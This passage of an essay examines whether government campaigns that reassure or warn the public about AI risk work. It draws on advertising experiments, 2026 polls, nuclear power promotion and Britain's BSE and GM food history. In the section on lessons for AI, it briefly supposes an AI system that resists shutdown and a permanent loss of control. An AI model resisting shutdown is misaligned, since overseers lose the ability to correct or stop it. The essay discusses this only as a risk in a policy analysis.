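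A fairer leaflet could briefly say: "Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2026 survey, the typical expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some researchers think the danger is much greater and others think it is tiny. Here is what we have tested, what went wrong, and what we do not yet know how to test." A ministry with a target for AI adoption might be reluctant to publish its test failures and the limits of its testing.

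## Do campaigns change what people think about AI?

A misleading leaflet does little harm if it changes nobody's mind, and most mass messages change very few minds. Some of the best measurements of how much such messages persuade people come from American presidential elections, because researchers can test real advertisements on voters who are still deciding.

### What one advertisement achieves

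For *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people with 49 advertisements during the 2016 campaign. In most weeks they took a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, randomly assigned some to watch one or two campaign advertisements and the rest to watch a car insurance commercial, and then gave everyone a short survey. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute any reliable difference between the groups' answers to the campaign advertisements.

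Researchers call that difference the effect size. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same average as if one viewer in 20 had moved a whole point and the rest had not moved. The effect on how people planned to vote was 0.7 percentage points, or 7 viewers in 1,000, with a margin of error from about −0.7 to +2.1, so the true effect may have been zero.

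To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.05 points would be about 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 standard deviations as a small effect.

The three researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects on some people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attacks worked about as well as praise. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight errors in the paper without changing any of its conclusions.

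The largest positive effect in any week was 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. Most of that was probably luck, since a few extreme results are expected by chance among 59 samples of about 1,000 people. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four of the 59, and three of those four showed advertisements that backfired. A ministry that tests ten slogans and prints the winner has a similar problem, because part of the winner's lead will be chance and the slogan will probably do worse on posters than it did in the test.

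Advertisements could add little to what voters already knew about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* reports that effects are still small but significantly larger in less prominent races, such as those for the House of Representatives, and that the number of advertisements matters more than their quality. AI may be more like a House race. Few voters rank it among their top issues, even among those who think it could end humanity, so many have probably not thought about it much and their opinions should be easier to change.

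The effects of health campaigns are harder to measure, because researchers can rarely choose at random who sees a national advertisement. They usually compare people who saw a lot of it with people who saw little, and those groups may differ in other ways. This is partly why researchers disagree about the effects of the American "truth" campaign.

### Why effects fade

Participants in the 2016 experiments answered questions right after watching, before anyone had contradicted the message, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A campaign's effect has to last until people vote, buy something or decide whether to use a new system at work.

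Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital advertisements in randomly chosen places, buying more than 1.1 million impressions, and then measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct on election day. The effect was small. They add that the effects of political messages usually disappear quickly, and quote Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who reviewed many such experiments and concluded that by the day of a general election "any early persuasion has decayed".

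Repetition can sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose, for illustration, that a poster raises the share of people who trust AI by 4 percentage points, and half of the effect disappears every week. After four weeks, only 0.25 points remain. But if the ministry puts up an equally effective new poster every week, the effect builds towards 8 points just after each poster and 4 points just before the next. Later posters would probably work less well than the first, so the real figures would be lower. Still, a government can repeat its message for years and put a phrase such as "Super Intelligence" on every letter it sends.

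Small effects can matter when the audience is large. The United States has about 260 million adults, so a message that permanently changed the minds of 1% of them would persuade 2.6 million people.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Most of the argument over AI language is about words that make software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept 815 of them after a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers.

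Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each subject had one version with human-like wording and one without. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models think, while another read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group, with 97 people in the final sample, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

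The human-like wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured both versions affecting readers in much the same way on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and was unclear on the thirteenth.

The articles about danger did make readers see AI's impact on society less favourably and feel less confident that testing can make AI safe. For the impact on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, they were 37 times more likely. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

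The result on safety testing deserves some caution because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, and compared the fifth group with itself rather than with people who had read something neutral. If the later questions tended to get more negative answers, opinions would seem to have fallen even if the reading had no effect. The question about society was a single item, so it does not have this problem. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed opinions about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to catastrophic risk.

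If dozens of human-like phrases over several pages hardly mattered, renaming AI may not do much to change how people feel about it either. But calling it "Super Intelligence" also makes a claim about what the technology can do, which is a bigger change than using a human-like verb. Hou and colleagues also say that repeated exposure might have effects that can't be detected in a single session.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger did not reduce people's worries about bias, misinformation and job losses. Critics often complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from such harms. Some participants read the catastrophe headlines, while others read about present harms or benefits. Participants worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe. The study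 had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Emma Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

A government therefore has little reason to fear that warning people about catastrophic risk will make them stop caring about fraud. The experiment does not show that warning only about fraud is safe.

Advocacy groups have tested messages too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern rose when messages dealt with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and argued that communication centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people put present harms first, and suggests that an official warning will be more effective if it begins with something people already recognise. The groups behind the paper want the public to act on AI, so they had a stake in finding an effective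 message, but no obvious stake in which message it was.

Newspaper-style texts are a rough guide to the effects of official campaigns, because people would probably respond differently to the same paragraph from a health ministry, a president or a magazine.

### Polls after the "hoax" posts

The Trump administration's campaign to reassure people about AI in September 2026 reached the whole country. Nine days after the president's first "hoax" posts, Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

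That poll cannot show growth, because it is a single measurement taken too early. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Trump began posting on the 14th. Some people answered before the campaign began and the rest had barely had time to hear about it, so the 63% is closer to a baseline than a measure of the campaign's effect.

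*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll that is a useful starting point. In the poll, 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate one, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Politico also asked about AI leaders' motives, which Trump's posts attacked. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If a later poll repeated this question and far more people suspected marketing, that would be better evidence of the campaign's influence than a change in general worry.

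Differences in poll wording can also create the appearance of a trend. In June, The Argument found that 27% of respondents thought extinction was likely. In mid-September, Politico found that 63% thought the risk was at least moderate. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. The same person could answer no to the first question and yes to the other two on the same day, so the increase from 27% to 73% may reflect the wording rather than a change in opinion.

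A fair comparison requires asking the same question in the same way before and after 14 September. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that data from repeated questions about AI are rare because most surveys are run only once. Gallup (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and YouGov have all repeated questions, but mostly too early to measure any effect of the campaign.

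| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Later poll taken after the posts began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% (2023) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) | Hardly: results were online by 15 September |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | No |
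| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same as the later answer (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |

The first three rows show that Americans were becoming more negative about AI before the president said anything about hoaxes. YouGov (2025) had already found concern about human extinction rising during 2025. The gap between conservatives and liberals in the YouGov row also opened before the campaign could have had much effect, though someone who saw only the September figures might credit the campaign with keeping conservatives calm while liberals grew alarmed.

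Only the last row covers the right period, and it shows almost no change. But its survey question was about daily life, while the posts were about takeover. People's opinions on whether AI will harm their jobs or their children's schooling could stay the same even if their opinions on extinction changed a lot.

Later polls found that the public was still worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. In October, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress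 Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The campaign clearly did not settle the matter, but three weeks was too short a time to expect that.

Trump may have more room to persuade Republicans than other voters. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 86% of Democrats disapproved of how he was handling AI policy. Among Republicans, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure.

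### Why the polls cannot show cause

Even perfect polls before and after the campaign could not isolate its effect, because other events around the same time could also have frightened people. The posts followed the hacking incidents and the AI company heads' warnings, and in the week before the posts an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

Suppose that 50% of people were worried when a campaign began and 57% were worried a month later. The news alone might have raised the figure to 60%, and the campaign calmed 3% of the public. Or the news alone might have raised it to 55%, and the campaign worried another 2%. The polls would be the same either way, so they couldn't show whether the campaign had reduced worry or increased it.

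Timing also makes it harder to tell whether campaigns work. Governments tend to start reassuring people when worry is already rising, so a reassurance campaign will often coincide with growing fear even if it works.

Comparing the United States with another country can help show whether a campaign changed opinion. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also rose in Britain after a week of warnings, and Trump was not trying to calm the public there. If pollsters asked the same question in both countries before and after, and worry rose by 8 points in Britain but by 5 in the United States, the 3-point difference would be some evidence that the campaign had worked. The evidence would be weak, because Britons also read American news and their own government was promoting AI at the time.

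A government could reliably measure whether its campaign changes what people think about AI by starting it a month early in some regions, chosen at random, and surveying all regions before and after. This can be done with posters and television advertisements, but not with a president's posts, which everyone can see at once.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local restrictions on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

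Votes on data centres are in some ways better evidence than polls, since people had to turn out and the result has consequences. But they don't necessarily show whether the administration's efforts to make Americans enthusiastic about AI have worked. The news organisation Capital B reported that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who believes the "hoax" posts may still not want a data centre next door, and someone who fears an AI takeover may vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue.

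The votes suggest a limit on what reassurance about AI takeover can achieve, because even a fully convincing case would not address concerns about electricity bills.

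## What does the promotion of nuclear power show?

Polls about AI campaigns cover only a few months, but governments promoted nuclear power for decades. Historians can now compare what officials told the public about it with what they wrote to each other.

### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would spread the benefits of nuclear energy around the world. His government acted on the offer, and by October 1956 it had agreements with 37 countries to build reactors.

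The speech also began a persuasion campaign with a military purpose. *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the “Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power”* (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011) describes a March 1953 meeting of the National Security Council at which Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they had to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. A Defense Department consultant, Stefan Possony, had argued that people would accept the bomb far more readily if atomic energy also had constructive uses.

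The Operations Coordinating Board, a body under the National Security Council, planned the campaign. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace* summarises the board's February 1954 draft, which proposed using broadcasters, schools, churches, trade unions and businesses. By December, the government's Voice of America radio service was giving the subject more attention than any other, partly as a "counterbalance to negative reactions abroad" to American bomb tests, according to the board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954). Audiences in 34 countries saw newsreel footage of peaceful uses without being told that it came from the US government. This was a milder version of what the GAO later condemned in the Armstrong Williams case.

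The same officials admitted in private that the world's hopes for nuclear electricity were higher than the technology and its costs justified. They proposed to publicise the difficulties because they feared that other countries would otherwise accuse the United States of withholding the technology. They also worried about the country's ability to "make good on its propaganda promises".

Osgood's *Total Cold War* shows that Eisenhower aimed his propaganda at Americans as well as foreigners. According to Big Think, the historian Spencer Weart thinks Atoms for Peace was less about developing nuclear technology than about countering fear of weapons and fallout.

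### Selling nuclear energy to Japan

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. By the next year, 32 million people, about a third of the country's population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. American officials responded by promoting nuclear energy in Japan with the help of Matsutaro Shoriki, who ran a national newspaper and a television network. Shoriki became the minister responsible for nuclear energy in 1955.

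The main event was a travelling exhibition about the peaceful uses of the atom, which over 2.5 million people visited. *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) found that American officials at first decided against showing it in Hiroshima because visitors might associate it with the bomb. The exhibition opened in the city's peace museum in 1956, and the city moved more than 2,000 objects out to make room, against the museum director's wishes. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, some of these objects were relics of the bombing that might have stirred up anti-nuclear or anti-American feeling.

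American officials reported that the campaign had almost eliminated "atom hysteria" by the beginning of 1956, but their own survey that April found that 60% of Japanese people expected nuclear energy to be more of a curse than a blessing. According to a later classified report cited by Tanaka and Kuznick, the share of Japanese people who equated "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958.

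A fall of 40 points in two years is far larger than any effect in the experiments on political advertising. The campaign was also much longer and broader than those advertisements, but there was no comparison group, and its organizers were measuring their own success. Many Japanese people also had their own reasons to want nuclear power. Zwigenberg describes a public that worried about the country's lack of fuel and admired modern science. Some scientists and politicians argued that the bombings gave Japan a special right to the technology. The campaign probably helped change opinion, but the surveys cannot show by how much.

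### An agency with two jobs

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1954, Congress told it to continue making weapons, encourage private companies to use atomic energy and protect the public from radiation, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work.

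In *Containing the Atom*, the NRC historian J. Samuel Walker describes how these duties conflicted over earthquakes. In 1966 the AEC's safety staff drafted a rule against building reactors in active earthquake zones. The division that developed reactors feared that the rules would exclude many sites and cost utilities too much. After long discussions with that division, the safety staff dropped the explicit ban from its 1969 draft, although the remaining rules still made building over an active fault very unlikely. Walker also shows that the AEC sometimes put safety ahead of promotion. It had refused to approve two plants in California, at Bodega Head and Malibu, because of earthquake risks.

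The AEC's record on weapons tests was worse. In spring 1953 it exploded 11 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. According to *ContamiNATION* (2024), a report by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, 4,390 of the sheep grazing downwind died that spring and summer. The AEC worried about the public's reaction and issued a press release denying that fallout had killed the sheep. Courts later disagreed about whether the agency had concealed evidence. In 1957 it gave local residents a booklet advising them not to worry about fallout.

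A congressional subcommittee investigated the tests in 1979. Its chairman, Bob Eckhardt, concluded that the government had known about the danger to people living downwind and had failed to protect them. The Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* reports that Eckhardt thought the government should at least have told them the exact time of each test. Residents who knew when the fallout was coming could have stayed indoors and avoided fresh local milk, but the advice not to worry gave them no reason to do so.

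### The accident study that the AEC held back

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but their guesses at its probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. The AEC published the study, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years.

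Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update in 1964. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the new estimates were even worse because reactors were now larger, with the highest at about 45,000 deaths. To put this in context, the AEC paid a contractor to estimate how likely a major accident was. With little operating data, the contractor could say only that there would be no more than one in 500 years of reactor operation. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second method gave far more optimistic results. Even the most pessimistic implied about one accident in a reactor that had been running since the time of the dinosaurs. The safety staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

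The update was not secret, but the AEC refused to give it to anti-nuclear groups or to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. It released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for the groups, threatened to sue. The public therefore learned of the 45,000 figure as something the agency had withheld.

By then the AEC had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, which produced the official figure of 3,300 prompt deaths. Lay people in Slovic's research gave far higher estimates. Wellock shows that AEC leaders wanted the new study to discredit the 1957 one. One commissioner, James Ramey, told colleagues: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The agency's leaders had decided what the public should conclude before the researchers had done most of their work.

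In August 1974, Norman Rasmussen, the engineer in charge, and Saul Levine, who managed the project, published a draft that put the yearly chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor, far higher than the 1 in a million that officials expected. They found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large failures that engineers had planned for. Critics found serious flaws in the study, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Later that year, the accident at Three Mile Island showed that some of its main warnings were right. A study that an agency commissions for publicity can still be useful if the researchers are free to reach unwelcome conclusions.

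The study came too late to save the AEC. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the agency in two (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and another agency took over energy research. Public support for nuclear power still fell throughout the 1970s.

### Japan's safety myth

The AEC told Americans that a severe accident was extremely unlikely. Japan's government and electricity companies told people that one could not happen. In 1993 a state-owned nuclear fuel corporation made a cartoon in which a boy drinks water containing plutonium and is unharmed. After the Fukushima disaster, investigators and journalists called the belief that a severe accident could not happen the "safety myth".

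Japanese officials had a reason to promise complete safety, because utilities needed the consent of the towns and fishing communities near each proposed plant. Japan was the only country that had suffered atomic bombings, and some communities might have refused a plant if officials had told them only that it was very unlikely to fail.

Promising that a nuclear accident is impossible can discourage a utility from making its plant safer. If the utility later wants to build a higher sea wall, residents will ask why a perfectly safe plant needs one. They may conclude that the company misled them, sue it, or demand that the reactors stop until the wall is finished. The utility can avoid these reactions by not building the wall. If it had promised only that an accident was unlikely, it could explain that the higher wall would make one even less likely.

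In October 2012 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, admitted to similar reasoning. It had feared that new measures against severe accidents would make nearby communities doubt the safety of existing plants, strengthen lawsuits and perhaps force it to shut reactors during the work.

Emergency drills have the same problem. In 2010 Niigata prefecture, which has Japan's largest nuclear plant, planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, advised that this would make residents needlessly anxious, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead.

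Officials also stopped asking some of the right questions about safety. A 1990 guideline let plant designers disregard a long loss of all electric power, because they could assume that power would soon be restored. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi site, where the reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, but the company did not build new defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled almost all of its backup power, and three reactors melted down. A government-appointed panel found that staff had been poorly trained for the emergency, according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*.

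Years without a disaster probably made the promise of safety easier to believe. But a reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year has a 96% chance of running for 40 years without one. The oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi had been running for almost exactly 40 years when the 2011 accident began.

Two inquiries in 2012 explained the failure differently. The government's panel concluded that officials and utilities could not see the danger as real because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety". By this explanation, their own campaign had misled the officials. The independent commission that Japan's parliament set up blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the accident "manmade", in a passage that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces. In its explanation, officials put their organisations' interests above public safety.

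Both could be partly right, since a promise of absolute safety makes precautions awkward whether or not officials believe it. It is harder to tell how much the promise mattered compared with money. TEPCO's admission shows that the promise added a reason for delay, but sea walls are expensive, and a company that had never promised anything might also have failed to build one in time.

### Why trust is hard to win back

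Slovic's best-known explanation for why people distrust the managers of dangerous technologies is trust asymmetry, the idea that they lose trust more easily than they gain it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), 103 university students judged whether each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant near their home would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

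Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. 50% of the students rated the effect at 6 or 7 when the news was that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, but only 18% did when the news was that they were healthier. The most effective good news was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal power to shut it down. 38% rated its effect at 6 or 7, which would have been an ordinary score for bad news.

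Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, but a safe year is hard to notice. People also tend to believe sources of bad news more readily than sources of good news, and those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The students were predicting their reactions to invented news, which may differ from how people react to real events. Two later surveys, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), found that people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered, along with whether the news was good or bad. The psychologists Mathew White and Richard Eiser found the asymmetry weaker for general policies than for specific events. Trust asymmetry is therefore a tendency that depends on the audience and the news, so mistakes may not always destroy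 trust and successes may sometimes build it.

When a cover-up is exposed, the public learns about both the danger and the dishonesty. This happened to the AEC with its accident study and, on a far larger scale, to Japanese officials after Fukushima.

### What fear of nuclear power cost

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than its opponents feared. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (Weart, 2012) argues that images of nuclear energy let fear rather than facts drive policy.

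That fear may have led to deaths. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors by 2022, and it burned more coal as they shut. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity became more expensive after Japan shut down its reactors, and people used less of it in cold weather. They estimated that the drop in use killed more people than the accident did.

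Excessive precautions can also cause deaths by making reactors too expensive to build. According to a *Book Review* of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, David Okrent, who advised the AEC on reactor safety, believed that people who pursue safety without regard to cost are killing people.

These estimates give officials a good reason to correct exaggerated fears of nuclear power. But the reassurance campaigns contributed to those fears. Japanese people had heard that a meltdown could not happen, and then three reactors melted down, so they had good reason to doubt the next official who told them a reactor was safe. An honest account of the risks might have left some people afraid in 1990, but it might also have reduced the number who were afraid in 2012.

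Support has since recovered in several countries. Gallup found that the share of Americans who favour nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. In Japan, a 2023 poll by the Asahi newspaper was its first since the disaster to find a majority in favour of restarting reactors. Concern about climate change and the high energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explain much of the recovery, so the recovery is weak evidence that official reassurance works.

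### What carries over to AI

The AEC's conflict of interest has a clear parallel in AI policy. Britain's DSIT, for example, promotes AI adoption and also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. This arrangement is not evidence that anyone has softened a test result, but the AEC's earthquake rules show that the place to look for a problem is in the changes promoters request before the safety staff publish.

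The lesson of Japan's safety myth applies to any government that promises there is no danger. When Trump told a conference that "the robots will not be taking over", he made the kind of promise that Japanese officials made about meltdowns. His administration could find it awkward to ask companies to rehearse shutting down an AI system that resists, because the rehearsal would imply that the warnings were not a hoax. But such a promise does not always keep a government from changing course, as Trump's accord with AI companies and his more cautious later remarks suggest. Japan's officials had repeated their promise for decades, which probably made it much harder to take back.

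AI companies face less pressure to make such promises to local communities. A Japanese town could refuse a reactor, but an American town that votes against a data centre still has no say in whether a company releases a new model.

Japan's engineers also knew how to protect a nuclear plant from a tsunami. They could have built a higher wall or moved the backup generators uphill. Nobody knows of comparable protections against an AI system much more capable than people, so a false promise of safety might do the most damage by discouraging the research needed to find them.

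Nuclear power's low death toll is the part of its history that applies least to AI. That toll covers decades of operation, including several severe accidents, after which engineers and regulators could improve other reactors. AI has no comparable record, and a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to improve later systems.

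## What does the promotion of genetically modified food show?

While Japan's electricity companies were promising that their reactors could not melt down, British ministers were telling people that beef was safe to eat. British cattle were dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brain. Officials thought people were very unlikely to catch it, but on 20 March 1996 the government announced that some people probably had caught it. The human form of the disease, variant CJD, is always fatal and has killed about 180 people in Britain.

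Genetically modified (GM) food comes mostly from crops whose genes scientists have changed directly, for example so that a plant survives weedkiller. It reached British shops in the same year, so people heard official assurances about it just after learning that the assurances about beef had been wrong.

### The campaign to reassure people about beef

The official BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied. Ministers sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry still called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake, because people felt betrayed when they learned that BSE had probably spread to humans.

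Officials at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that does not seem to infect people. Later research cast doubt on this. The government did not conceal the research, but it never told the public that the chance of human infection now looked different.

The word "safe" also misled people. Beef was supposed to be safe because slaughterhouses removed the brain, spinal cord and other risky parts, but some official statements left out this condition. According to the BSE Inquiry, these statements gave people the impression that BSE could not infect humans, which was a significant reason they later felt betrayed.

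The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous by weakening the safety measures, as happened in Japan. The inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible risk to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks BSE is harmless to humans has little reason to make sure every piece of spinal cord is removed. The inquiry also found significant failures of enforcement.

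The Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat, went further than ministers. Driver (2000), in *BSE*, reported that the inquiry criticised the Commission's 1995 advertising for hyperbole, and that the Commission's 1990 statements had suggested the existing precautions were unnecessary.

In a parliamentary debate on the BSE inquiry, one speaker said that the government had not trusted the public to understand risk and uncertainty, and quoted Lord Phillips's view that the object of its presentation "was sedation" (Hansard, 2001). Losing the public's trust changed how the British state approached GM crops. *The origins of the debate* explains the state's new interest in consulting the public partly as a reaction to BSE and partly as an attempt to regain trust.

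### Does knowing more make people accept GM food?

Reassurance was much better justified for GM food than it had been for beef. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Many people continued to oppose them. If the deficit model is right, they should drop their opposition once they learn the science.

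*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested that prediction on 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Each survey asked people factual questions and asked for their opinions. One true-or-false item was that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. (Both contain genes.) For each survey, the researchers calculated how much more favourable attitudes were among people who knew more, after allowing for age, gender and education.

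The average link between knowledge and attitudes was 0.08, so people whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable, on average. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that difference would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered from least to most enthusiastic, to about 53rd place.

The link between knowledge and attitudes depended on the subject. It was about 0.14 between general scientific knowledge and attitudes to science in general, but almost zero between that knowledge and attitudes to GM food. Knowledge of biology and genetics was more strongly linked to attitudes to GM food. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' model puts that link at about 0.07.

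Even that small link may not be an effect of knowledge, since people who like biotechnology may read more about it. Allum and colleagues did not try to explain the link. They cite an earlier British study in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Teaching people about GM crops could therefore strengthen their views without changing the average opinion.

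Supporters of the deficit model can cite *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which found that people who knew more science had more positive attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. But a government promoting a technology needs people to accept it, and a general liking for science is a poor guide to whether they will. Correcting a mistake about tomatoes is still worth doing, because people should not have to decide what to eat based on a false belief.

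### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. To find out what the public thought, it funded a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board managed. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2003), the debate opened on 3 June with the first of several regional events, after which anyone could organise a local meeting or take part online.

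About 20,000 people attended 675 meetings, and the public returned 36,557 feedback forms, according to *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, published by the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch. The organisers also sent out a video of farmers, scientists and consumers talking, but people largely ignored it, according to an Open University course.

The forms were overwhelmingly hostile. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that people feared harm to health and the environment, and distrusted the motives of the government and of companies such as Monsanto, which sold GM seeds. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that the more people engaged with the subject, the more their attitudes hardened.

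This is weaker evidence against the deficit model than it appears, because people chose whether to take part. Those who already disliked GM food were more likely to attend a meeting about it, and the people who cared most probably also read the most. The board partly allowed for this by holding ten closed discussion groups, which excluded people already involved in the controversy and met at the beginning and end of the debate, but ten groups are too few to represent the country.

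*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the answers on the forms with those of a representative sample of 1,363 people, who were asked equivalent questions shortly after the debate. According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the evaluation's main result was that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were undecided.

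The representative sample was less than a twenty-fifth the size of the pile of forms, but it was a far better guide to public opinion. The largest group was undecided, so campaigners could not claim to speak for the nation. Still, opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, and Pidgeon said the survey confirmed widespread concern and a wish for independent regulation.

Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, later told the Open University that the GM debate was "cheese-paring" because the government did not want many people to join in. A parliamentary committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed its small budget and tight deadline, according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003). The board running the debate did get its budget doubled and was given more time.

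The debate also had a legal problem that more money could not have solved. The European Union decided whether to approve each crop, and Britain could refuse one only by finding new evidence of harm to health or the environment. If citizens objected to Monsanto's power over farmers, ministers could not lawfully refuse a crop for that reason. In March 2004 the government conditionally approved one GM maize, and its maker, Bayer, withdrew it the same month.

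### Feed Your Mind

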